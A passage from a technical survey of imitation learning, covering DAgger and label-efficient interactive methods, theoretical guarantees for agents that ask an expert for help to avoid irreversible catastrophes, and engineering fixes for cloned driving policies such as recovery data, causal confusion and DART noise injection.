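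Behavior cloning didn't improve as the expert drove more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell that picks randomly among several policies while driving, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and didn't fall at all after 15.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the results of its actions. The learner saw only features of the image and decided which of four buttons to press. It collected 5,000 situations per round. The score was the distance Mario covered before he died, ran out of time or finished the stage. Stages averaged about 4,200 to 4,300 units in length.

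The cloned policy often left Mario standing against an obstacle. The expert planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its demonstrations never included getting away from a wall. DAgger collected expert labels for that situation and learned to jump free. It averaged 2,980 units when the expert controlled Mario only in the first round, and 3,030 when the expert's share of the steps halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the occasional expert action freed Mario during data collection, which made the data more varied. When the expert's share shrank by only a tenth per round, learning was delayed and the score was still rising at the end of the experiment.

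DAgger helped much less in a third test, reading handwritten words letter by letter. Its accuracy was 85.5%, compared with 83.6% for ordinary supervised training. The learner's previous guess was only a small part of its input at each letter, so its mistakes changed later inputs very little.

These tests don't show how much of the gain comes from having more labels and how much from labeling the situations the learner reaches. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) separates the two effects in an object-retrieval experiment. With 26,373 labels each, a policy trained on the expert's situations scored 66.7% on 511 test scenes, and one trained on the learner's scored 87.8%. Increasing the labels on the expert's situations to 111,555 raised the score only to 78.8%, while DAgger scored 90.7% with the same number. Most of DAgger's improvement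 came in its first round of corrections.

The racing game was designed so that falls had minor consequences. After each fall, the game put the kart back in the middle of the track and the lap went on. The experiment therefore resembles the road with a shoulder, even though the drop looks deep on the screen. It shows that a learner can stop falling after enough corrected mistakes, provided those mistakes are tolerable.

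### Do corrections save the expert any work?

The case for DAgger became weaker when Foster and colleagues replaced cloning's quadratic bound with one of order R · log|Π|/n. The general guarantee they give for DAgger, with n attempts that the expert labels from start to finish, is of order

u · T · log|Π| / n.

If each step earns at most one unit of reward, R can't exceed T, so DAgger's guarantee is no better unless u is well below 1.

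A better analysis of DAgger can't restore its advantage in general, because Foster and colleagues' lower bound, a loss of order T/n, also applies to methods that query the expert. The bound holds even when u is only 1 and the learner knows how the environment responds. For example, a set of demonstrations may miss a rare situation, such as fog, that the learner can't cause. The learner's own attempts are then as likely to miss it as the expert's, and if they do, the expert never gets to label it.

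*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) had already proved that, in the worst case, loss grows with T² even when the learner can query the expert. That result covers policies that can differ at every step, and it doesn't limit how much loss a mistake can cause. Interaction does help such policies when mistakes can be corrected with little extra loss. For that case, Foster and colleagues give a bound for a version of DAgger that replaces T² with uT. They add that nearly all practical systems use one policy for all steps, so this exception rarely applies.

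Some tasks can still benefit, and Foster and colleagues construct two where the benefit is large. In one, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but correcting a mistake at the second step is simple. Cloning needs many demonstrations to learn the pattern, while DAgger can get the first step wrong and learn the correction. In the other, a learner could tell at once which policy the expert follows by reaching a situation that he never visits. Neither cloning nor DAgger is designed to find it, but a learner that deliberately explores can do so and then match the expert after a few attempts. Both advantages depend on the learner going somewhere the expert wouldn't, so they are available only where such visits are acceptable.

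The proofs against DAgger also assume that the policy class contains the expert's policy. In *To Distill or Decide?*, the learner saw less than the expert, and its loss grew more slowly with the horizon under DAgger than under cloning. The paper suggests recoverability as the likely reason. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) also argues that interaction becomes necessary when the learner can't represent the expert's policy and the expert never enters some of the situations the learner gets into. The paper shows that a good simulator can replace further questions to the expert if the expert enters all of those situations at least occasionally. The simulator predicts which situations the learner will end up in, and training gives more weight to the expert's recordings of them.

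Another reason for corrections is that experts slip. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an expert who slips at random with probability η at each step, and a learner that should perform as well as the expert would without slips. They prove that the number of demonstrations cloning needs can then grow exponentially with the horizon T, as 1/(1 − η)^T. At a slip rate of 5%, only about one in 170 recordings of 100 steps is free of slips, and only those are sure to show the final steps of a perfect attempt. A learner that acts without slips can reach those steps itself and ask the expert what to do there. If the rate and pattern of the slips are known, the number of rounds it needs grows only polynomially with T. Adam Block is an author of both this paper and the one by Foster and colleagues.

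### Paying by the label

Counting complete attempts ignores the option of having the expert label only some steps. An expert who labels every step of a 1,000-step attempt provides 1,000 labels, many of them for nearly identical situations. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) count individual labels instead and prove that, by this measure, interaction can beat cloning even if the learner's policy class contains the expert's deterministic policy.

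Li and Zhang's algorithm, STAGGER, makes a full attempt with the current policy, asks the expert for the right action in one randomly chosen situation from that attempt, and updates the policy before the next attempt. The finished agent picks one of the policies from training at random and uses it for the whole attempt. Li and Zhang also analyze TRAGGER, a version in which the expert labels every step of each attempt. The table shows each method's guarantee when the expert gives m labels in total.

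| Method | How the expert spends m labels | Guaranteed loss, without constants and δ | Attempts the learner makes in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning with the logarithmic loss | m/T complete demonstrations | R · T · log\|Π\| / m | None |
| TRAGGER | Every step of m/T attempts | R · T · log\|Π\| / m | m/T |
| STAGGER | One random step in each of m attempts | u · T · log\|Π\| / m | m |

STAGGER replaces R with u. An answer about an isolated situation may take more of the expert's time than one recorded step of a demonstration, say C times as much, so STAGGER's guarantee is better only if C is much smaller than R/u. On the 100-step road with a shoulder, R/u is 100, so the guarantee is better even if an answer takes several times as long as a recorded step, but beside the cliff R/u is 1 and STAGGER has no advantage.

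This result is consistent with Foster and colleagues' analysis, which counts whole attempts. One attempt yields a single label in STAGGER and T labels in their analysis. Li and Zhang don't count the learner's attempts, and they leave an analysis that does to future work.

### Demonstrations at the edge, corrections on the slope

STAGGER begins with an untrained policy. If mistakes can't be undone, the policy's first attempts end early and reveal little about the rest of the task. WARM-STAGGER therefore first uses demonstrations to discard every candidate policy that contradicts a recorded action, then runs STAGGER with the remaining policies. Li and Zhang prove that WARM-STAGGER's guarantee is not much worse than the better of the guarantees for cloning and STAGGER alone.

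WARM-STAGGER can also do far better than either cloning or STAGGER, as in an imaginary walk along a cliff. The expert usually stays on the edge, where any wrong action is fatal. Now and then he moves onto a safe slope, where a wrong action leads only to a rest area. A walker who doesn't know the way out of the rest area stays there until the attempt ends. The expert never goes there, so no demonstration shows the way out. Cloning has to learn the right action almost everywhere on the slope to avoid getting stuck. STAGGER keeps falling off the edge before it has learned to walk along it. WARM-STAGGER learns to walk along the edge from demonstrations and learns the way out of the rest area from a single correction.

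In a simulation with 200 situations on the edge, 1,000 on the slope and attempts of 100 steps, 800 recorded steps were enough to give WARM-STAGGER a clear lead at equal cost. With only 200, it still had to explore the edge before it could reach the slope safely. A bound in Li and Zhang's proof limits the expected number of edge situations missing from the data to about 80 after 200 recorded steps, 5 after 800, and practically none after 3,200. The learner may step off the edge in any situation that is missing. The demonstrations removed the danger here because the edge had few distinct situations and the expert visited them constantly, but they would have missed a hazard that the expert rarely encountered.

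Li and Zhang also tested the methods in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on four walking or hopping figures with attempts of 1,000 steps. The expert was a trained neural network, which can easily label any isolated situation. On several tasks, STAGGER matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, and its advantage was larger on the harder figures. TRAGGER often did worse than cloning. Early policies drifted into uninformative situations, and the expert had to keep labeling them until the attempt ended. This problem was milder for the two figures whose attempts stop when they fall.

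WARM-STAGGER used up to 400 labels for the easier simulated figures and 1,200 for the harder ones, with between an eighth and a half of them coming from demonstrations. It performed about as well as STAGGER when both kinds of label cost the same. When a correction cost twice as much as a demonstrated step, it did better than demonstrations or corrections alone on all four figures, given a suitable share of demonstrations. Li and Zhang acknowledge that their theorems cover choices from a list, not the continuous motor commands used in these experiments.

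The same number of labels can require far more attempts with one method than another, which matters when attempts are expensive or life-threatening. For cloning, 1,200 labels came from an expert walking 1,200 steps, or little more than one attempt. For STAGGER, they came from 1,200 separate attempts by a half-trained learner, up to 1.2 million steps in total. The expert gave advice on one step in each attempt and prevented none of the falls.

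## What proofs say about asking for help when a mistake is final

DAgger's corrections come after the learner has acted, so they can't prevent a fatal mistake. An agent that asks for help before it acts could avoid one if it knows when to ask. Several proofs show that such an agent can stay about as safe as its expert while asking in a shrinking share of situations. These proofs rely on strong assumptions, and without those assumptions some agents are almost certain to fail.

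### Why ordinary guarantees allow fatal mistakes

Most guarantees for learning agents, like the no-regret property behind DAgger, require only that the average regret per round, measured against a reference policy, go to zero. An agent that makes √T mistakes in T rounds meets this standard. It makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in a million, so its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. That is good progress if each mistake costs a little money, but if each mistake is a car crash, the agent can't continue after the first one.

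*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a two-state example of the difficulty. In the first state, action *a* earns a reward of 1 in every round, while action *b* moves the agent to a second state, which Kosoy calls a trap, where it earns nothing forever. In another possible environment, the effects of the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can find out only by trying an action, and either action leads to the trap in one of the two environments.

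Most theory avoids the problem by ruling out traps, which are situations the agent can't recover from. Some proofs return the agent to the start after every attempt, and others assume that it can reach any state from any other. Another approach compares the agent with the reference policy only from the situation the agent has reached. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) objects that an agent in a trap then counts as a success, because no policy could do better from there. According to Kosoy, algorithms with such guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

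### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the sum of rewards with a product. In round t, the agent observes an input x_t, a list of n numbers that describes the situation. It then either picks an action itself or asks the expert and carries out the answer. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) of an action y_t is the probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs of all rounds gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. If π* is the expert's policy, the regret is

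R_T = ∏ μ_t(x_t, π*(x_t)) − ∏ μ_t(x_t, y_t).

An agent with a payoff of 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds falls only 0.001 short of perfect on average, but has a 37% chance of surviving them all. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the total regret to go to zero, not just the average. They also want the agent to become self-sufficient, so that the share of rounds in which it asks for help goes to zero. The agent learns only from the expert's answers. It never observes the payoffs, because in reality one sees whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

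Both goals refer to the planned length of the run, T, which the agent knows in advance and uses to decide how cautious to be. Later good behavior can't cancel a risk the agent has already taken. The claim is that an agent set up for a longer run can have a lower total risk.

The agent also needs some way to apply an answer to situations it hasn't asked about. For this, Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. For any two inputs x and x′, and some fixed number L,

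|μ_t(x, π*(x)) − μ_t(x, π*(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The left side is the change in safety from using the expert's answer for x′ in situation x, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs. If L is 1 and the inputs are 0.01 apart, using that answer adds at most one percentage point of risk. The agent doesn't need to know L.

This condition rules out sudden danger. If the expert brakes in one situation and accelerates in a very similar one, accelerating in the first must be almost as safe as braking. Where the expert is perfectly safe, a wrong action can mean certain death only if the situation is at least 1/L away from every situation in which the expert would choose that action. In the follow-up paper, Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots of 3 and 3.1 millimeters on an X-ray, which usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 millimeters, a suitable numerical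 description would have to place the two spots far apart.

### Why the agent may have to keep asking

Local generalization alone isn't enough for an agent to avoid catastrophe while rarely asking for help. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which an algorithm asks for help goes to 0 as the number of rounds, T, grows, its worst-case regret goes to 1. So when T is large, there are problems on which the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the expert would be certain to avoid.

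In the constructed problems, the input is a single random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The interval is divided into equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which action is safe there. The wrong action is harmless at the borders of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where it is as risky as L allows. The answer to a request for help in one section gives no information about which action is safe in the others.

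Suppose that L = 1, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. At least 90% of the sections then contain no answer, and in those sections the agent is wrong about half the time. Each wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and a 1 in 40,000 chance on average. But the agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000.

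Asking more questions helps the agent survive, but a problem with more sections can offset that benefit. With 10,000 questions and 50,000 sections, the agent's chance of survival is still only about 14%. The effect of adding sections is limited because wrong actions become less dangerous as the sections shrink. With as many sections as rounds, even an agent that was always wrong would have a fair chance of surviving. The proof therefore uses many more sections than questions and many fewer sections than rounds. On long runs, this is possible only if the share of rounds in which the agent asks shrinks toward zero. The proof doesn't cover an agent that always asks in one round out of ten, but such an agent needs supervision forever.

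### When the agent can ask less and less

The construction works because the expert's policy can have any number of unrelated pieces. Plaut and colleagues obtain a positive result by assuming that this policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn in the standard online setting, where no mistake is final. Two measures of a class's complexity determine whether it can:

- The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of two actions.
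- The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best learner by choosing the situations one at a time.

The theorem requires either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension and inputs that are spread out. Inputs are spread out if, for some fixed σ, no set of them is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a uniform draw.

For two actions, the algorithm works as follows:

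1. It gives a weight to every policy in a finite approximation of the class. In each round it draws one of these policies at random, favoring those with more weight, and considers the action that policy proposes.
2. In a small random share of rounds it asks the expert whatever the situation, and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with him.
3. In the other rounds it searches its stored answers for a nearby situation in which the expert chose the proposed action. If it finds one within a set distance r, it carries out the action. If not, it asks and stores the answer.

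The second step keeps wrong actions rare, and the third limits the damage from each, because local generalization caps the added risk at L · r. The difference between two products of probabilities is never more than the sum of the round-by-round differences, provided the first is at least as large in every round. The agent's added chance of catastrophe is therefore at most the number of its mistakes times L · r. With a suitable r, and leaving out logarithms and factors that don't depend on T, the bounds are

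- added chance of catastrophe: T^(−1/(2n+1))
- expected number of questions: T^(1 − 1/(4n+2)).

Regret and the rate of asking both go to zero, but very slowly if n, the number of values describing a situation, is large. When n is 1, a run a thousand times longer has a tenth of the risk. When n is 10, the same improvement takes a run 10²¹ times longer, and the formula gives about 720,000 questions in a million rounds. These are worst-case bounds, so an agent might do much better in practice, but n is far larger than 10 for a camera image.

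### A gauge with one threshold

An appendix to the paper gives a simpler algorithm for inputs that are a single number. Suppose a machine has a gauge that reads between 0 and 1. The expert keeps the machine running at readings up to 0.61803 and shuts it down above that, but the agent doesn't know the threshold. Let L be 1, and let the planned run last a million readings. The agent divides the scale into 10,000 buckets, each 0.0001 wide, and the threshold falls in the bucket from 0.6180 to 0.6181.

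- The first reading in this bucket is 0.61801. The agent has no answer for the bucket yet, so it asks, and the expert keeps the machine running.
- The next reading there is 0.61808. The agent reuses the answer, although the expert would now shut the machine down. Because the two readings are in the same bucket, this mistake adds a risk of at most 1 in 10,000.
- After 100 readings in the bucket, the agent splits it at 0.61805. The lower half keeps the old answer. The upper half has none, so the agent asks at the next reading there and learns to shut the machine down.
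- The threshold is now in a bucket half as wide, where a mistake can add at most half as much risk. The agent splits this bucket in turn after another 100 readings.

The agent makes mistakes only in the bucket that contains the threshold at the time. Over a million readings, these mistakes add at most 100 × (0.0001 + 0.00005 + 0.000025 + …) = 0.02, or two percentage points, to the expert's risk. The agent asks at most once per bucket. It starts with 10,000 buckets and splitting creates at most 20,000 more, so it asks for help on at most about 3% of the readings.

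The splitting is needed because an opponent could otherwise repeat the reading 0.61808 for the rest of the run. Under local generalization, the wrong action at that reading can carry a 1 in 20,000 risk of catastrophe each time, so close to a million repetitions would make one practically certain.

Threshold policies like this one have infinite Littlestone dimension, because an opponent can keep forcing mistakes by choosing readings ever closer to the threshold. They are therefore unlearnable in the standard setting, which allows such an opponent. The gauge agent can still learn them because mistakes that close to the threshold are nearly harmless.

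If every wrong action were fatal, asking for help would fail even for simple policies and random inputs. Plaut and colleagues prove this for an expert who takes one action inside a single small interval and the other action everywhere else. Over a long run, an agent that asks in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero will almost certainly get an input from the interval before it has learned where the interval is.

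### When actions determine what comes next

The 2024 model compares agent and expert on the same sequence of inputs, so it doesn't measure whether the expert would have reached better situations. It also doesn't reward progress on the task, so a car that stayed parked could get a perfect score. The 2025 follow-up addresses both points. Its environment is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent may be unable to leave some states, and nobody resets it.

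In the follow-up, regret is the difference in total reward between two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the expert and one by the agent. If the expert's first action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 in every later round and the agent's leads to one that gives no reward, the agent's regret over T rounds is T − 1. Plaut and colleagues prove that the average regret per round still goes to zero, and so does the rate of asking for help. Total regret and the total number of requests are both of order T^(1 − 1/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithms and constant factors.

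The proof adapts any standard algorithm that learns well when it sees the right action after every round to this harder problem. First, it lets the algorithm see the right action only when the agent asks, which happens in randomly chosen rounds, k of them on average. This is a form of active learning, in which the learner has to request its data. If the original algorithm has a regret of R(k) over k rounds, the new one has at most (T/k) · R(k) over T rounds. The proof then adds the rule about unfamiliar situations, so that the agent follows the algorithm in situations close to those with stored answers and otherwise asks. This extends the guarantee against catastrophe to any suitable learning algorithm.

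The last step shows, without changing the algorithm, that an agent with this guarantee also earns almost as much reward as the expert. Since the agent never observes payoffs, it behaves the same whatever they are, so the guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that represent the probabilities of moving into particular states. The guarantee then limits how far the agent's states can drift from those the expert would have reached. A small average regret is meaningful because a 1% chance of falling into a trap in the first round would by itself reduce the whole run's expected reward by about 1%, however long the run.

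The follow-up measures regret about catastrophe in two ways. Additive regret sums the differences between the expert's payoffs and the agent's, which Plaut and colleagues interpret as the total amount of irreversible damage. Multiplicative regret compares the logarithms of the expert's and the agent's overall chances of survival. Suppose the expert is always safe, one agent takes a single risk of 50%, and another takes fifty risks of 1%. Both agents have an additive regret of 0.5, but the first survives with a probability of 50% and the second with about 61%. A payoff of zero raises additive regret by only 1, but it makes multiplicative regret infinite because of the logarithm. The multiplicative bound therefore requires every payoff to stay above some positive minimum. The theorem about reward uses additive regret and doesn't need that condition.

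### Earlier guarantees, and what each compares the agent with

In *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2005) used an expert's initial demonstrations to make deliberate exploration unnecessary. The agent fits a model of the environment to the demonstrations, then repeatedly runs the policy that is best according to the model. When an attempt goes worse than predicted, the new data show where the model was wrong. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of attempts the agent needs to come close to the expert's performance grows only polynomially with the number of states, or with the dimension of a linear system. The agent needs no further help from the expert, but it must be able to start again after a bad attempt, and the method does not prevent crashes.

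In Kosoy's method, the expert can act in the agent's place during training, and the agent can end up better than the expert. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the expert's policy. At regular intervals, it samples one hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. It takes an action only if the expert might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. Otherwise, it lets the expert act. The expert must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state must take an optimal action with at least some small probability ε. An expert who avoided traps but chose the best action only one time in ten would qualify, and the agent could learn to choose it almost always.

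Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy and uses an effective horizon H, roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the agent. Total regret is of order H^(3/4), so the loss per step goes to zero as H grows. The number of decisions the agent hands over is of order H^(1/4), which increases only from 10 to 100 when H goes from 10,000 to 100 million. But both bounds also grow at least as fast as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so a hundred hypotheses multiply them by at least a thousand. The result also requires finite numbers of states and actions.

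*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of possible environments, whose behavior may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent considers the most probable models of the world, taking enough of them to make up a set share of its belief, such as 95%. It picks the policy with the best worst-case reward among them. To decide whether to ask the expert, it randomly draws one model of the world and one of the expert, and asks if they suggest that the expert could get sufficiently more reward than this worst case.

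In the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the expert's from the situation the agent has reached, and the probability that it asks for help goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause an event of a given kind, even if its designers can't describe that event. This guarantee covers only events that have never happened, so if the expert causes an accident while in control, it doesn't rule out the agent repeating it. The agent is an idealization, because computing the required probabilities isn't feasible in general.

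In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the agent gets no rewards and only tries to reproduce the expert's behavior, again without resets. It keeps several plausible models of the expert and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one model assigns 70% to the expert turning left and 30% to turning right, and another assigns 50% to each. The agent then turns left 50% of the time, turns right 30% of the time, and asks the expert the remaining 20% of the time. As the plausible models come to agree, it asks less often.

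The theorem limits how likely an event can become with the agent if that event would be unlikely with the expert in control throughout. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented travel agency, where an employee picks restaurant features for three demanding clients. A client quits when the recommendations clearly no longer follow that client's preferences. The agent started with about half a million possible models of the employee. In 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of 487 questions and no client quit. Most steps needed no recommendation, and the questions amounted to about 4% of the steps that did.

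| Method | What the proof guarantees | Compared with | Help from the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | Nearly equal reward after enough attempts | The expert | Demonstrations at the start |
| Kosoy | Loss per step goes to zero as the horizon H grows | The best possible policy | Order H^(1/4) decisions |
| Cohen and Hutter | At least equal value in the long run; probably no unprecedented events caused by the agent | The expert, from the agent's current situation | Probability of asking goes to zero |
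| Cohen and colleagues | A limit on the probability of events that are unlikely under the expert | The expert in control throughout | Probability of asking goes to zero |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Total added chance of catastrophe goes to zero | The expert on the same inputs | Order T^(1 − 1/(4n+2)) questions |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Average loss of reward goes to zero | The expert in a separate run | Order T^(1 − 1/(2n+2)) questions |

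### How safe the expert has to be

All of these guarantees depend on the expert, and even a good expert may not be safe enough on long runs. An expert with a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe per round has only about a 0.005% chance of surviving a million rounds. In the 2024 model, any agent's regret is then at most 0.005%, even if it causes a catastrophe in the first round. The follow-up avoids this by comparing logarithms, so that regret depends on the ratio between the agent's and the expert's chances of surviving. But the agent still has no guarantee of surviving if the expert wouldn't. Plaut and colleagues accept this and suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no almost perfectly safe expert exists for it.

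Kosoy's condition is stricter still, because it requires that the expert have no chance of entering a trap. The algorithm treats an action as safe if the expert might take it, so an expert who slips once in a million times could lead it to treat a trap as safe. The imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tolerates rare slips better, because it also learns how often the expert takes each action.

Asking an expert for help is safer in one way than having him watch and intervene. Cohen and Hutter warn that an expert may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if he would never follow it himself. When the agent asks, the expert only has to say what he would do next, without working out what the agent is about to do wrong.

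### What happens when no answer comes

In the models of Plaut and colleagues, the expert answers every question before the agent acts. This is plausible for a medical system that can wait for a doctor to look at a scan, but less so for a car at speed, where waiting has consequences and people may not respond quickly enough.

A few missing answers can undo the guarantee, because the agent asks for help in exactly the situations where it has no limit on the harm a wrong action could do. Suppose it asks 30,000 questions, gets no answer to 1% of them, and has to guess. If each guess has a 1% chance of being fatal, the agent has about a 5% chance of surviving all 300 guesses. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that an expert may not always be available and leave learning without one to future work.

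The expert is also busiest early on, when almost everything is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues' agents start with no data and have to learn about new situations by asking. The follow-up suggests that recorded demonstrations could replace many of these questions, much as they reduce the need for corrections in WARM-STAGGER.

### Telling a new situation from a familiar one

The agents in both papers by Plaut and colleagues can only tell when to ask for help if they can measure exactly how far a situation is from the nearest stored answer. They don't need to know what the numbers in the situation's description mean, but the distances must satisfy local generalization. The follow-up compares measuring these distances exactly to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and it describes building such a detector as a major open problem.

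For example, a picture of an empty street and one of the same street with a ball rolling into it differ in only a few pixels, but a driver would brake for the ball because a child may follow. If the agent measures distance by pixels, it may treat the pictures as similar and reuse the answer for the empty street without asking. Local generalization could still hold formally with an enormous L, but the bound on the risk grows in proportion to L and would then be too loose to be useful. The agent also has to observe everything relevant that the expert observes, or it may not notice that a situation is new.

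The agents in Kosoy, in Cohen and Hutter, and in Cohen, Hutter and Nanda compare the predictions of competing hypotheses, so they don't need a measure of distance. But one of the hypotheses has to be true. If all of them are wrong about the ball in the same way, their predictions about it match, and the agent again has no reason to ask for help.

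## Experiments with demonstrations alone

An agent that learns only from recorded demonstrations can't ask an expert what to do in a situation the recordings don't cover. Engineers have tried adding the missing situations to the recordings, or changing the policy so that its small errors do less damage. They have mostly tested whether a cloned policy stays on course. In games with rated players, they can also test whether a cloned policy can become better than the players it learned from.

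### Mistakes made on a computer

Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), a team at the chip maker NVIDIA, updated ALVINN's shifted pictures in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. They mounted three cameras behind a car's windshield. The left and right cameras recorded the road as the middle one would have if the car had been off center, so the team got real pictures of that mistake without anyone having to drive off center. Software generated other shifts and all rotations, treating everything below the horizon as flat ground. The team paired each altered picture with a steering command that would bring the car back to its proper position and direction in two seconds.

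*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a retrospective on the project, describes a simple early test with cameras attached to the hood by suction cups. A network had to identify whether the left, center or right camera took a picture. A network that can do this can also detect which way a car has drifted.

By March 2016 the team had collected about 72 hours of driving, but trained the network only on the parts where the driver stayed in a lane. The network had about 250,000 adjustable weights, some fifty times as many as ALVINN. On a typical drive in New Jersey, it steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. It also drove 10 miles of a highway without the driver taking over. In simulated tests, Bojarski and colleagues counted each takeover as six seconds. If takeovers on the road took as long, 98% would mean about one every five minutes,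 so the driver still had to be ready at all times. They wrote that the car would slowly drift off the road if the network were trained without the altered pictures, but they reported no test of this.

Two years later, Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, found plain cloning inadequate even with far more data. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) trained a network on 30 million examples, equivalent to about 60 days of continuous driving. The network received a drawing of the scene from above, with other vehicles as boxes, so it didn't have to interpret camera images. It predicted the car's path, which a separate controller followed. The cloned policy still got stuck behind parked vehicles on narrow streets or hit them, even where it could have edged past.

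The drawings made it easy to create examples of mistakes. Bansal and colleagues kept the start and end of a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to half a meter in each direction, turned the car there by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path through the new point, so that the second half showed the car recovering. They discarded paths with impossibly sharp curves and gave the synthetic examples a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the network wouldn't learn to swerve.

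Bansal and colleagues deliberately kept some invented paths that ran into other vehicles or off the road, because the real recordings contained no collisions and imitation alone gave the network only indirect evidence that it should avoid them. They added a penalty for any overlap between the car's predicted position and another vehicle, so the network could learn from failures that existed only as overlapping boxes in a drawing. The resulting policy handled complex situations in simulation and drove a real car through turns, stop signs and traffic lights. But the programmers had to decide in advance what counted as a failure, and Bansal and colleagues thought that highly interactive maneuvers such as merging might still require exploration.

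### Copying the wrong cue

Recovery examples don't help a policy that has learned to respond to the wrong cue. ChauffeurNet's input included the car's recent positions. In the recordings, a car approaching a stop sign has usually begun to slow down, so these positions alone predict quite well that it will keep slowing. A network can therefore learn to brake only when the car is already slowing. When that network drives, nothing starts the braking, and the car never stops at the sign. Bansal and colleagues removed the past positions from half of the training examples, so the network had to learn when to slow down from its other inputs.

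This is an example of causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes the problem for a learner that sees everything the expert sees but isn't told which parts the expert responds to. An extra input, such as the trail, can then improve predictions on the recordings but make the policy worse. A test on held-out recordings won't reveal the error, because the misleading cue is present there too.

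De Haan and colleagues' remedy separates the input into distinct factors, trains a policy that can work with any subset of them, and then searches for the right subset by acting in the environment. With 20 factors there are about a million subsets. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* reports evidence of the problem in natural imitation tasks, but De Haan and colleagues had validated the remedy only in simpler, synthetic versions. The search also brings back some of the trial and error that imitation was supposed to avoid, because the agent has to act on wrong hypotheses to rule them out.

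Later methods tried to avoid this search:

- *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) concentrates on policies that repeat the expert's previous action. Because the misleading cue is known, the learner never has to act during training.
- Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary the situation in which an attempt starts and use the results to decide which inputs to hide. Under certain assumptions, they prove that the method never hides an input that influences the expert. They tested it on two small control problems, balancing a pole and moving an arm to a target.
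- *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where a person was looking, which indicate what in the image mattered to them. It can be combined with an earlier method that hides whole objects at random during training.

Causal confusion makes memory risky for a cloned policy. A longer history gives the policy more of the information the expert had, but also more of the expert's past behavior to extrapolate. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, give this as the reason most robot policies look at only the latest one or two images.

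### Disturbing the expert on purpose

Pomerleau gave up the idea of swerving on purpose partly because the network might have copied the swerves. *DART* (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories; Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem by having the machine add random noise to the expert's commands during the demonstration. The noise pushes the machine slightly off course, and the learner copies how the expert responds. The expert stays in control throughout, and no half-trained policy has to act.

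The noise should be about as large as the learner's own errors. If it is too small, the recordings don't cover the situations the learner will reach, and if it is too large, the expert spends the demonstration fighting disturbances that will never occur. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021) explains how DART sets the level. The mismatch between the noisy expert's attempts and the learner's is at most

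T · √(½ · KL(learner ‖ noisy expert)),

where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. DART chooses the noise that makes this bound small, then repeats the calculation as the learner improves. If the noise follows a bell curve, its variance should roughly equal the learner's average squared error in copying the expert. A learner that typically misses the right steering angle by two degrees calls for jolts of about two degrees.

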